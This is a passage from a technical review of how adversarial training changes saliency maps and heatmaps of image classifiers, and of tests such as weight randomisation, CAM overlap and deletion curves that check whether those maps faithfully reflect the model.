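This expression also measures how closely the image and the gradient point along the same line, which Etmann and colleagues call alignment. For an image of two pixels with values 0.6 and 0.8, the distance to the decision boundary is 1 if the weights are also 0.6 and 0.8. The distance falls to 0.6 with weights of 1 and 0, and to 0 with weights of 0.8 and −0.6. A classifier with weights of a given length is therefore hardest to fool when its saliency map looks like the image.

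To a first approximation, a ReLU network without biases behaves the same way if $z$ is replaced by the gradient of the difference in score between the predicted class and its nearest competing class. If the network has biases, the alignment plus a bias term is only an upper bound on the approximate robustness, so a network with high alignment can be robust but isn't guaranteed to be.

Etmann and colleagues tested on MNIST and ImageNet whether saliency maps align more closely with the image in more robust networks. They made the networks robust by penalizing large loss gradients instead of using adversarial training. Median alignment rose with median robustness, though it levelled off on MNIST. For individual images, alignment and robustness were highly correlated on MNIST but showed no visible correlation on ImageNet, so a clear map of one photograph is poor evidence that the photograph is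 hard to attack.

Because the alignment formula takes an absolute value, higher alignment can mean that the gradient more strongly resembles either the image or its negative. On ImageNet, the median of $x^\top z/\|z\|$ before taking absolute values was close to zero, so the gradient pointed partly against the image in about half of the cases. Alignment also depends on preprocessing, since subtracting a constant from all the pixels changes $x$.

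### Shape or texture?

Zhang and Zhu asked whether the outlines in the maps correspond to a difference in how the networks classify images. For each dataset, they compared nine adversarially trained networks with an ordinary network and an undertrained one. The undertrained CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 86.79%, close to that of the adversarially trained networks, but no robustness. It served as a control for the effects of lower accuracy.

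In the SmoothGrad maps, the adversarially trained networks responded mainly to contours, while the other networks' maps were noisier. A further experiment altered the test images to destroy either texture or shape. Of the images each network had originally classified correctly, the table shows how many it still classified correctly after the alteration. Caltech-256 and Tiny ImageNet are datasets of larger photographs. The last column is for a training budget of 8/255.

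| Alteration | Dataset | Ordinary | Undertrained | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repainted in the style of a random painting | Caltech-256 | 16.83% | 9.75% | 19.75% |
| Repainted in the style of a random painting | Tiny ImageNet | 7.25% | 7.16% | 18.81% |
| Cut into 4 by 4 patches and shuffled | Caltech-256 | 51.50% | 33.41% | 20.14% |
| Pixel values pushed towards 0 or 1 | CIFAR-10 | 31.06% | 26.13% | 64.64% |

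Repainting changes the texture and roughly preserves the shape, and shuffling does the opposite. The results are consistent with the maps, although the gain on repainted Caltech-256 images is small. In another test on Caltech-256, an adversarially trained network kept 71.1% of its correct answers when fine detail was removed from the images, compared with 15.8% for the ordinary network. When only the fine detail remained, the adversarially trained network kept 3.6% and the ordinary one 16.5%.

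CIFAR-10 has only the last test in the table, because Zhang and Zhu considered its images too small for repainting and shuffling. The test, which they call saturation, changes a pixel value $v$ between 0 and 1 to

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{sign}(2v-1)\,|2v-1|^{2/p}$$

Setting $p = 2$ leaves the image unchanged. With $p = 1024$, the setting in the table, a pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.998 and 0.4 becomes 0.002. This removes shading and keeps strong edges, but it can also turn faint differences between neighbouring grey pixels into black and white speckle. A network that is less sensitive to small differences could do better on these images for that reason alone, so the CIFAR-10 results are weaker evidence of a preference for shape than the results on the larger photographs. When Zhang and Zhu instead faded the CIFAR images towards grey, with $p = 0.25$, the adversarially trained network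 had no advantage (26.05% compared with 27.36%).

The maps depend on the type of attack used in training. Zhang and Zhu also trained a network on attacks that warp the image slightly instead of changing pixel values within a set limit. Its maps differed from those of the PGD-trained network, and it was about as vulnerable to PGD as an ordinary network.

### Why a maximum-norm budget favours sparse gradients

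*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) traces the sparsity of these networks' saliency maps to the norm that limits the attack. In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, an attacker who can change each input value by at most $\epsilon$ can lower a score $w^\top x + b$ by at most $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $w$ is also the score's gradient and $\|w\|_1$, its $\ell_1$ norm, is the sum of the absolute values of its components. Adversarial training has to compensate for this drop, so it acts like a penalty on $\|w\|_1$.

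An $\ell_1$ penalty favours a few large weights over many small ones. Suppose an image has two pixels with values 1 and 0.5, and the classifier needs a score of 2. Weights of 2 and 0 give this score, and so do weights of 1.6 and 0.8. Under a maximum-norm budget of 0.1, the attacker can lower the first score by 0.2 and the second by 0.24, so the sparse weights are safer. Under a Euclidean budget of 0.1, the reductions are 0.2 and 0.18, so the spread-out weights are safer. The theory therefore predicts sparse gradients for the maximum norm but not for the Euclidean norm.

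Lunk and colleagues' theorem extends the argument to networks with two layers, that is, one hidden layer of ReLUs, that separate two classes. It describes a limit in which the number of training images and the width of the hidden layer grow without bound, while the attack budget and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) shrink to zero at linked rates. With $n$ images and $n$ hidden units, for example, both could be $n^{-1/3}$. At least a subsequence of the trained networks then approaches a classifier $f$ with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such classifiers, $f$ minimises

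$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1\,\big(\mu_0(x)+\mu_1(x)\big)\,dx + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ describe how the images of each class are distributed. The integral is the average $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient over the data. The term $[f]_{\mathcal B}$, the Barron semi-norm, measures complexity by the size of the weights needed to represent $f$, and $\alpha$ is the limiting ratio of weight decay to attack budget. When several classifiers are equally accurate, this training therefore favours one with small gradients in the $\ell_1$ sense.

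The theorem doesn't cover the deep networks researchers use on CIFAR-10, or problems with more than two classes. It applies to a close variant of adversarial training that matches the original only for special loss functions, not the usual cross-entropy. It also assumes that the data fill the whole input domain, whereas photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values.

Experiments suggest that the explanation holds more widely. Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several budgets and five random seeds each. As the budget grew, the average $\ell_1$ norm of the gradients fell and more gradient components dropped below fixed thresholds. Even networks trained with small budgets had sparser gradients, at about the same clean accuracy.

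Thresholds alone can mislead, because halving every gradient puts more of them below a threshold without changing the rescaled map. Lunk and colleagues therefore also computed the Hoyer sparsity, which ignores overall scale. For a gradient $g$ with $d$ components it is

$$\frac{\sqrt d - \|g\|_1/\|g\|_2}{\sqrt d - 1}$$

The Hoyer sparsity is 1 for the weights 2 and 0 in the example, and 0.18 for 1.6 and 0.8. On CIFAR-10, it rose with the perturbation budget when networks were trained on maximum-norm attacks. Training on Euclidean attacks also lowered the $\ell_1$ norm, but the Hoyer sparsity hardly changed and even fell at larger budgets. This difference is the best evidence for the theory, because a general effect of robustness would have appeared with both kinds of attack.

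They also trained two-layer networks, which are closer to the theorem's setting, to distinguish frogs from ships in CIFAR. The Hoyer sparsity was 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay, 0.20 after adversarial training, and 0.22 after the variant of adversarial training that the theorem covers.

An $\ell_1$ penalty favours few bright pixels but doesn't determine where they are, so sparsity alone doesn't explain the outlines. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* illustrates the interpretable gradients of robust networks with a ResNet-50 trained on Euclidean attacks, for which Lunk and colleagues' theory predicts no sparsity. The two effects usually reported, sparser maps and maps closer to outlines, may therefore have different causes.

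### Sparser maps, but less stable ones?

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (March 2026), Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi compared several properties of the maps from an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one, and an adversarially trained one with an extra smoothing step. The table gives their results for a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. The last three rows describe plain gradient maps for the predicted class, averaged over 1,000 test images that all three networks classified correctly.

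| Measure | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| Gini index (higher is sparser) | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Relative output stability (lower is better) | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ROAD score (higher is more faithful) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Adversarial training limited perturbations to 0.1, or about 25 steps on the 255-step scale. The paper doesn't give the limit for the test attack, so the 54.3% isn't comparable with Zhang and Zhu's 44.81%.

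The Gini index measures how unequally a map's brightness is divided among its pixels. If a share $s$ of the pixels are equally bright and the rest are black, the index is $1-s$. The rise from 0.49 to 0.68 is therefore like shrinking the bright part of such a map from 51% of its pixels to 32%.

Relative output stability compares how much the map changes with how much the logits change. For a map $\phi$ and logits $z$, it is

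$$\mathrm{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\big(\phi(x)-\phi(x')\big)/\phi(x)\right\|}{\max\left(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

where $x'$ ranges over nearby images with the same predicted label and the division by $\phi(x)$ is pixel by pixel. The small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. A high value means that the map changed a lot while the logits barely moved.

Bhusal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes maps sparser but less stable in this sense. However, the measure can get worse even if the map becomes steadier. Suppose a perturbation changes an ordinary network's map by 4 (relative to its size) and its logits by 2, a ratio of 2. If adversarial training reduces these changes to 1 and 0.4, the ratio rises to 2.5, although the map changes only a quarter as much. This could well happen, since adversarial training is meant to steady the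 output. Dividing by $\phi(x)$ also penalises sparse maps, because a pixel that goes from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as a change of 100%.

Their other stability test gave the opposite result. They added Gaussian noise to the images, kept the copies whose label hadn't changed, and compared the maps using SSIM. By this measure, adversarial training made the maps more stable on all three datasets.

The remedy is a small block after the network's first convolutional or residual block. It blurs each feature map $A$ with a 3 by 3 Gaussian filter $\mathcal G$, mixes the channels with a learned 1 by 1 convolution, and adds the result to the original:

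$$A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(\mathcal G(A)\big)$$

The block is meant to damp rapid changes in the feature maps that would otherwise make the gradient jumpy. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes, it improved relative output stability from 13.12 to 11.77. On CIFAR-10, it hardly helped (2.55 to 2.54). For integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, the value fell from 4.48 to 4.36 in the main results, but a later table in the paper gives 4.16 instead of 4.36. The improvement of 0.12 is hard to rely on because it is smaller than this discrepancy of 0.20.

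People preferred the smoothed maps. Bhusal and colleagues showed gradient maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, without telling them which network had produced which map. On a five-point scale, the students rated how sufficient the explanations were at 2.08 for the ordinary network, 2.99 for the adversarially trained one and 3.33 with smoothing. Asked which of the three maps was the most comprehensible, 58% chose the smoothed map, 27% the adversarially trained network's and 15% the ordinary network's.

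The students also rated whether a map made them trust the classification, with averages of 2.02 for the ordinary network and 3.08 and 3.14 for the other two. Yet the two networks they trusted more make about twice as many errors on clean CIFAR-10 images as the ordinary one. The ratings therefore show how convincing the maps look, but not whether the classifications deserve trust.

### Does training for stable maps make a classifier robust?

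If robust training improves the maps, training for better maps might also make a network robust. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, made the strongest case for this with CAM. They measure the total change in the maps $I$ for the true class $y$ and the wrong class $y'$:

$$D = \tfrac12\left(\|I(x,y)-I(x',y)\|_1 + \|I(x,y')-I(x',y')\|_1\right)$$

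If the map values add up to the logit, a successful attack must make $D$ at least half of the true class's original lead. The attack has to close that lead by lowering the true class's logit, raising the other class's, or both, and a logit can't change by more than the total change in its map. In the earlier cat photograph example, the cat led by 1.5 on the clean image, so $D$ had to be at least 0.75. When the map values are divided by four, the number of cells, so that they add up to the logits, attack 1 gives a $D$ of 1.5.

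The guarantee requires maps for both the true class and the wrong class, because an attack can leave the true class's map unchanged and only add evidence for the wrong one. It also requires signed maps, because Grad-CAM's ReLU removes negative values, so the map no longer determines the logit.

Boopathy and colleagues then trained networks to keep $D$ small under the worst perturbation they could find. They weighted every wrong class by its probability, because the defender doesn't know which one an attacker will choose. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 under PGD with 200 steps.

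| Training | Clean | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 | Budget 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.5% | 7.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Adversarial | 72.0% | 48.5% | 17.0% | 8.5% |
| Stable maps, true class only | 68.5% | 36.0% | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| Stable maps, all classes | 73.5% | 48.5% | 27.0% | 21.0% |

Training for stable maps clearly made the network more robust than ordinary training did, but its advantage over adversarial training is less certain. The adversarially trained network kept only 17% accuracy at 8/255, while Zhang and Zhu's kept 44.81%, though theirs had a different architecture and faced fewer attack steps. The accuracies also appear to come from about 200 images, so the ten-point lead at 8/255 would amount to 20 images.

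The result doesn't show that *clear* maps make a network robust, either. Because a CAM adds up to its logit, keeping the map stable also keeps the logit stable, which is close to what adversarial training does directly. The method still searches for a worst-case perturbation of every image during training, but it leaves out the classification loss on attacked images.

Other attempts have worked on the gradient itself. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) trained MNIST networks to give more stable saliency maps, with little effect on classification accuracy. But stable maps don't guarantee a robust classifier. In tests by Boopathy and colleagues, also on MNIST, a network trained with an earlier method that stabilises integrated gradients was 98.5% accurate on clean images but only 0.5% accurate under a strong attack, compared with 89% for adversarial training.

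*An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a method by Chan and colleagues that forces a network's gradients to contain enough information to reconstruct a natural image. The network became robust to certain PGD attacks, especially when they added some adversarial training. *Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (2021) describes another attempt to gain robustness by guiding the saliency map, motivated partly by the fact that adversarial training requires so much computation. It builds on Etmann and colleagues' upper bound on robustness, but raising that bound does not necessarily make a network more robust.

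Etmann and colleagues had warned of a confounding factor in such experiments. A natural penalty for poor alignment is

$$\lambda\left(\|x\|^2\|\nabla z_c\|^2 - \big(x^\top\nabla z_c\big)^2\right)$$

A network can lower this penalty by making its gradient resemble the image or by making the whole gradient smaller. Smaller gradients can make the network more robust whatever the map looks like. A fair test would compare networks whose gradients are equal in size but differ in how closely they align with the image.

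### A clearer map or a more faithful one?

Adversarial training changes the network but not how the map is computed. As explained earlier, the speckle in an ordinary network's gradient map reflects real sensitivities, so if it disappears after adversarial training, that is probably because the new network is less sensitive to those pixels. The new network's speckle-free map therefore can't explain why the old network mistook a cat for a dog.

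A map can also be tidy without good evidence for its target class. Lunk and colleagues computed maps of a hummingbird photograph for the classes "goldfish" and "tennis ball". The adversarially trained networks' maps were sparser and more structured than the ordinary network's for these wrong classes too.

The ROAD scores in Bhusal and colleagues' table bear more directly on faithfulness. The ROAD test replaces the pixels that a map ranks highest with noisy estimates from the surrounding pixels, and measures how much the network's output worsens. The score for CIFAR-10 gradient maps rose only from 0.20 to 0.23 after adversarial training, and on Fashion-MNIST it fell from 0.22 to 0.21. Even the rise may not mean that the maps became more faithful, because the scores come from different networks, and the adversarially trained one might be more sensitive to replaced pixels wherever they are.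 Replacing random pixels in both networks' input images would show whether it is.

Image selection can also distort a comparison of clean and attacked maps across the two kinds of network. Based on Bhusal and colleagues' accuracies, of the images each network had classified correctly, PGD fooled the ordinary network on about 95% and the adversarially trained network on only about a third, probably those it had classified by a narrow margin. To avoid this distortion, a researcher can use only images on which the attack fooled both networks.

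## Tests of whether a map reflects the model

People can prefer and trust a map without evidence that it reflects the model. Researchers have therefore devised tests that don't depend on how a map looks. In some, they randomize the network's weights and check whether the map changes. In others, they alter the image where the map is bright and check whether the network's output changes.

### Scrambling the weights

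*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* introduced the parameter-randomisation test in 2018. The researchers computed a map for a trained network, replaced the output layer's weights with random numbers, and computed the map again. They then worked down through the network, randomising one more block each time, until no learned weights remained. A map that explains what the network has learned should change as these weights are replaced.

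They ran the test on Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and on smaller networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but not on CIFAR.

| Method | Effect of scrambling from the top down |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changes clearly |
| Grad-CAM | Changes, but SSIM stays high |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change almost at once, but the object stays visible |
| Guided back-propagation | Hardly changes |
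| Guided Grad-CAM | Hardly changes |

The paper concludes that plain gradients and Grad-CAM pass, while guided back-propagation and guided Grad-CAM fail. Grad-CAM's result depends on the measure. On Inception v3, the SSIM between Grad-CAM's original and scrambled maps was about as high as for the two methods that failed.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers scrambled several blocks of the network, the bird in the photograph was still visible in the map. But when they kept the signs of the values, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately. The bird stays visible because the method multiplies by the input. When the researchers multiplied images by random vectors instead of gradients, the results still looked like the images, especially for digits on a black background.

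In a second test, the researchers trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of them. Accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. Plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided back-propagation maps changed too, but they still gave positive values to most of a handwritten digit, and a viewer could easily have accepted them as an explanation.

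Some of these maps also resemble the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained network. The paper explains why using a network with a single 3 by 3 filter, whose outputs pass through a ReLU and are summed to give the score. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on where around that pixel the filter's response is positive. In an area of even brightness, the response is positive everywhere or nowhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern of positive responses changes, so the edge shows up in the map whether or not it matters for the class.

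### Guided back-propagation as image recovery

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argue that guided back-propagation partly reconstructs the input image. They prove that in a network with one convolutional layer, random weights and enough filters, the guided back-propagation map for any class approximates the input image.

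For example, suppose a patch has two pixels with values 2 and 0, and the layer has filters with weights (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only the first two filters respond positively to the patch, so only they are active. Suppose also that the layer contains each filter twice, once with a weight of 1 to the cat logit and once with a weight of −1.

- The plain gradient adds the active filters with both signs, and they cancel to (0, 0).
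- Guided back-propagation drops the negative signals and adds the rest: (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which is the patch.

If we reverse all the weights to the logit, as for a class with the opposite preferences, the guided result is still (2, 0). A filter is active only if it points roughly towards the patch, so adding the active filters with positive weights recovers the patch whatever the class.

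The recovery is only partial because trained filters aren't random. Many first-layer filters respond to edges, so patches without edges drop out of the map. Nie and colleagues tested which layers cause this by loading trained weights into VGG-16 up to a chosen layer and leaving the later layers random. The guided map lost more of the background as they added trained convolutional layers. Training the fully connected layers as well made almost no difference, although those layers turn the features into class scores. So the guided map reflects some of what the network has learned, but little of how it chooses between classes.

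They also computed maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images. The plain gradient maps for the two classes differed far more than the guided maps did.

In one experiment, they used FGSM to make VGG-16 label a panda "busby", a tall fur hat, and compared the maps for the clean and attacked images. The plain gradient map changed considerably, while the guided and deconvolution maps stayed almost the same. This is only one image, but it shows that an unchanged guided map is poor evidence that the network's response is unchanged.

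### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that the test's result depends on the task. They built images containing two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit, so the correct map for the same image differs between the networks. Both the plain gradient and guided back-propagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network. Yona and Greenfeld therefore see no reason in this kind of test to prefer either method.

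This needn't contradict Nie and colleagues. Convolutional layers trained to name digits may stop responding to shapes, and the guided map would then omit the shape whatever the upper layers do. The test shows that guided back-propagation can distinguish two networks with different tasks. Comparing clean and attacked images, however, requires a map that can separate the evidence for two classes within one network.

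*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* raises two further objections. One is that noisy maps tend to score well on the test. A method that returned a new random picture each time would get an excellent score, because its maps before and after scrambling would be unrelated. With the usual constants, two unrelated noise maps with equal means and standard deviations of 0.2 have an SSIM of about 0.01. Plain gradients are noisy on most networks, so part of their good result may come from the noise.

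The other objection is that scrambling the top layers doesn't change everything below them. In the two-channel network, the clean cat photograph has an ear response of 4 in the top left and a snout response of 2 in the bottom right. If the last layer gets random weights $a$ and $b$, the new map for "cat" is

$$\begin{pmatrix}4a&0\\0&2b\end{pmatrix}$$

The other two cells are correctly 0 for every choice of weights, because nothing in them can affect the logit. A faithful map therefore has to keep some resemblance to the original.

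Strong responses also tend to stay important. If $a$ and $b$ come from the same normal distribution around zero, the top left has the larger absolute value about 70% of the time. If one response were ten times as strong as the other, the figure would be 94%. The paper proves a general version for groups of units.

Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, preserve even more. When the researchers scrambled single layers of a ResNet-34, its 1,000 logits remained clearly correlated with the original ones. For one convolution in the last stage, the map hardly changed, because most of the signal went around the scrambled layer. CIFAR ResNets also have skip connections.

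The same paper compared the randomisation test with an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The researchers replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions of each photograph with blurred copies and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided back-propagation, which does badly when weights are scrambled, clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients on the occlusion test. The regions it marks evidently matter to the network, but an edge detector might also do well, because blurring destroys edges and texture, which guided maps tend to mark.

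Both objections are compatible with the idea that a map should change when the model does. The paper recommends using randomisation as a yes-or-no test, not as a way to rank the methods that pass. On that reading, changing more than Grad-CAM doesn't make plain gradients better. The case against guided back-propagation as a map of *class* evidence remains fairly strong, because it rests on Nie and colleagues' theory and class comparisons as well as on the randomised networks.

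### Heatmaps in regions that can't affect the output

A heatmap method can pass the randomisation test and still fail in other ways. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau reported in 2024 that CAM methods can highlight parts of an image that cannot affect the network's output.

Grad-CAM's averaging step alone can cause such an error. In the earlier fully connected example, the weights for "cat" were 3 in the top left, −1 in the bottom right and 0 in the other two cells. If the response of 4 in the bottom right were in the bottom left instead, Grad-CAM would still make it as bright as the response of 4 in the top left, even though the network would multiply it by zero. HiResCAM would correctly give it 0.

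This error can occur in a VGG network with fully connected layers and in a ResNet's earlier layers, but not in the last convolutional layer of a CIFAR ResNet. If an attack strengthened the response in the bottom left of the example, the heatmap would seem to show that this area caused the new label, even though it had no effect on the label.

### Nearly the same heatmap for two classes

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested whether heatmaps distinguish between a network's top two predicted classes. For each photograph, they computed a map for each class and measured how many of the brightest 5% of pixels the maps shared. A method passed if a statistical test showed that the median overlap was below 50%. They tested five common CAM methods on four CNN architectures and two datasets, and most of the methods failed.

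The threshold is lenient, since two unrelated maps would share only about 5% of those pixels. But a large overlap doesn't prove that the maps are wrong. If the top two classes are terrier and poodle, the evidence for both is probably on the dog. In a network with average pooling, where the average of a CAM's cells is the logit (leaving out the bias), two similar maps can both be correct and still be unhelpful:

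$$M_{\text{cat}}=\begin{pmatrix}10&2\\2&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad M_{\text{dog}}=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The logits are 3.5 and 3, so the network chooses "cat". Both heatmaps peak in the top left and look almost identical. The top left contributes equally to both classes, and the 0.5 difference comes entirely from the faint cell in the top right. An attack could change the label by altering that one cell, and the bright region of both maps would stay in the top left.

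Williamson and colleagues propose a remedy that removes what the target class shares with the classes the network most often confuses with it. If $\gamma$ is the gradient for the target class and $\bar\gamma$ the average gradient for the confused classes, their method uses

$$\gamma^\perp = \gamma - \frac{\langle\gamma,\bar\gamma\rangle}{\|\bar\gamma\|^2+\varepsilon}\,\bar\gamma$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They report less overlap between classes than with the other methods, and a similar drop in confidence when they remove the brightest pixels.

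The formula works as intended when two classes depend on the same features, but it can mislead when a feature supports one class and counts against the other. In the two-channel network, the weights for "cat" are 2 for ears and −1 for snouts, and the weights for "dog" are −1 for ears and 2 for snouts. With "dog" as the confused class, the formula turns the cat weights into 1.2 and 0.6. A snout then counts as evidence for "cat", although it lowers the cat logit. Subtracting the dog weights, as Finer-CAM does, gives 3 and −3, which correctly describe the cat's lead over the dog. Finer-CAM is therefore the safer choice for an attack that turns a cat into a dog.

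### Cells that depend on distant pixels

A heatmap cell can also depend on pixels outside the block it covers in an overlay. Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, used a kind of adversarial attack to find which pixels a cell depends on.

1. Choose one cell of the last convolutional layer and add up the sizes of its activations across all channels.
2. Compute the gradient of this sum with respect to the pixels, and change the image slightly to reduce it.
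3. Repeat this 500 times, so that the cell's activations shrink towards zero.
4. Subtract the original image from the result. The pixels that changed most are those that the cell depends on.

When a ResNet-101 with a 7 by 7 grid processed a photograph of a bear, some cells depended on a small area such as the head or an ear, while others drew on much of the body and the background. In the shallowest of the face-recognition networks, cells mostly matched the pixels beneath them, but in the deeper ones, cells in the top row responded to the middle of the face.

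Zhang and Günther's evidence does not fully support their conclusion that CAM-based methods are unreliable. They show only a few example images and blur the result, which makes each area look larger. The 500 steps can also take the image far from the original, so changing those pixels is one way to deactivate a cell, but they may not be what activated it.

Still, the examples agree with the earlier arithmetic for ResNet-20 on CIFAR. A direct check would be to add the perturbation only outside a cell's block of pixels. If the cell changes about as much as it does under the full attack, its brightness is weak evidence about the pixels beneath it.

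### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test measures whether the pixels that are bright in the map matter to the output. The program removes pixels from the highest-ranked down and records the probability of the target class after each step. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly. Suppose the probability starts at 0.9 and the program removes a third of the image at a time. If it falls to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the average height of the curve is 0.30. If another map gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, the average is 0.63, so the first map did better. An insertion test adds pixels to an empty or blurred image in the same order, and a higher curve is better.

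A program can't remove a pixel from a CNN's input, so it has to replace it with something else, such as black, grey or a blurred copy. A black square adds edges of its own and may be unlike anything in the training data. The class probability may then fall because the image is unusual rather than because it has lost evidence.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) measured how much this choice matters by repeating the deletion test with several kinds of replacement on a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into three classes. The table gives the area under the curve for some of the methods tested, where lower is better. Gradient attention rollout combines a transformer's attention weights with gradients. The last column shows results for removing patches from the transformer's computation altogether, which a CNN doesn't allow.

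| Ranking of the patches | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Removed entirely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method barely beat a random order, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. When the patches were removed entirely, all three methods did far better than random. The black value was well outside the range of real scans, which probably disrupted the classifier's response wherever the patches were.

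Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking of the methods depends on the replacement, but the same two methods lead in every column of their table, and the differences between those two are within the margin of error. The replacement had a larger effect on how much better than random a map seemed than on the ranking. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, and the results may differ for CNNs and for photographs.

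Replacing pixels in an adversarial image also removes the perturbation there, so the wrong label may disappear because the attack no longer works, even if the replaced region held no special evidence for that label. If the clean image is available, its pixels make unusually good replacements. Restoring them in the order the map ranks them shows which parts of the perturbation the wrong label depends on, and every intermediate image stays within the attack's perturbation limit. The map is informative if its order restores the true label sooner than a random order does.

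### A heatmap on the object can still be unfaithful

A heatmap that covers the object may not reflect how the model made its prediction. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, using 3,064 brain MRI slices on which radiologists had outlined the tumours. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise three types of tumour, once in the ordinary way and once with an extra loss that encourages Grad-CAM heatmaps to stay consistent when the image is flipped or cropped.

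| Measure | Ordinary training | With consistent heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap's peak lies on the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the heatmap on the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The heatmaps moved towards the tumours, but of the three faithfulness scores, insertion improved, deletion got worse, and the third didn't change. These differences are no larger than the variation across the five parts of the data, so the study gives no good evidence that faithfulness improved, though a small gain remains possible.

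The opposite case occurs with pituitary tumours in the same data. The ordinary network classified them correctly about 95% of the time, but its heatmap peaked on the tumour in only 7% of the images. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a program can tell the tumour types in this dataset apart without using the tumour, partly from which slice of the brain the image shows. A heatmap that peaks outside the tumour could therefore correctly show what the network uses.

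The second row of the table gives $S$, the share of a heatmap that lies on the object. For a CIFAR image of a cat, $S$ can show that an attack moved the heatmap off the cat, but testing whether the network stopped depending on the cat requires altering the image or the activations. Eshghi and colleagues add that a faithful map may reveal a shortcut that people would rather the model didn't use, in which case the map should be bright outside the object.

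### Maps that expose a shortcut on CIFAR-10

Birchfield demonstrates this with two small CNNs. He trained the first to tell cats from automobiles, with 300 CIFAR-10 images per class. He trained the second on the same images after adding a white square of 5 by 5 pixels to the top left corner of every automobile image, so it could learn the square instead of the car. The table shows each network's accuracy and how often each map's brightest point fell inside the square's position.

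| Network | Test images | Accuracy | Saliency peak in the corner | Grad-CAM peak in the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Without square | 86.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Ordinary | With square | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortcut | With square | 98.0% | 96% | 100% |
| Shortcut | Without square | 63.0% | 56% | 92% |

The accuracies show that the second network depends on the square. Both of its maps peaked there far more often than chance would predict, since the square covers only 2.4% of the image. The maps of the ordinary network, which serves as the control, never peaked on the square, so the methods weren't simply marking the most conspicuous thing in the picture. This is good evidence that simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM can locate what a CIFAR network uses, at least when the network relies almost entirely on one small region.

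The 92% in the last row is harder to interpret because blank heatmaps may have inflated it. Birchfield takes it as a sign that Grad-CAM is the more trustworthy detector, since it points to the corner even when the square is absent. But Grad-CAM's ReLU can leave a heatmap completely blank, and a program that looks for the maximum of a blank map usually returns the first pixel, which is in the top left corner. The chapter doesn't say how it treated such maps. Repeating the experiment with the square in another corner would show whether they inflated the result.

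The demonstration also had a known answer, so Birchfield knew which corner to check. A one-pixel attack likewise gives a single place to check, but PGD spreads its perturbation over the whole image.

### Which CIFAR findings does this weaken?

Aldahdooh and colleagues' saliency panel almost certainly shows guided back-propagation, so image recovery is a simpler explanation for much of what they saw. Partially copying the input would produce saliency around the object in a CIFAR photograph, where the background has texture, but not around a white digit on black. The spread of the saliency is therefore weak evidence that the background distracts the network. The mismatch between their saliency maps and heatmaps is also less surprising if the saliency maps mostly reproduce the image, and over-parametrised classifiers need not be the cause. Their guided Grad-CAM panels have the same problem because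 the fine detail comes from the guided back-propagation map.

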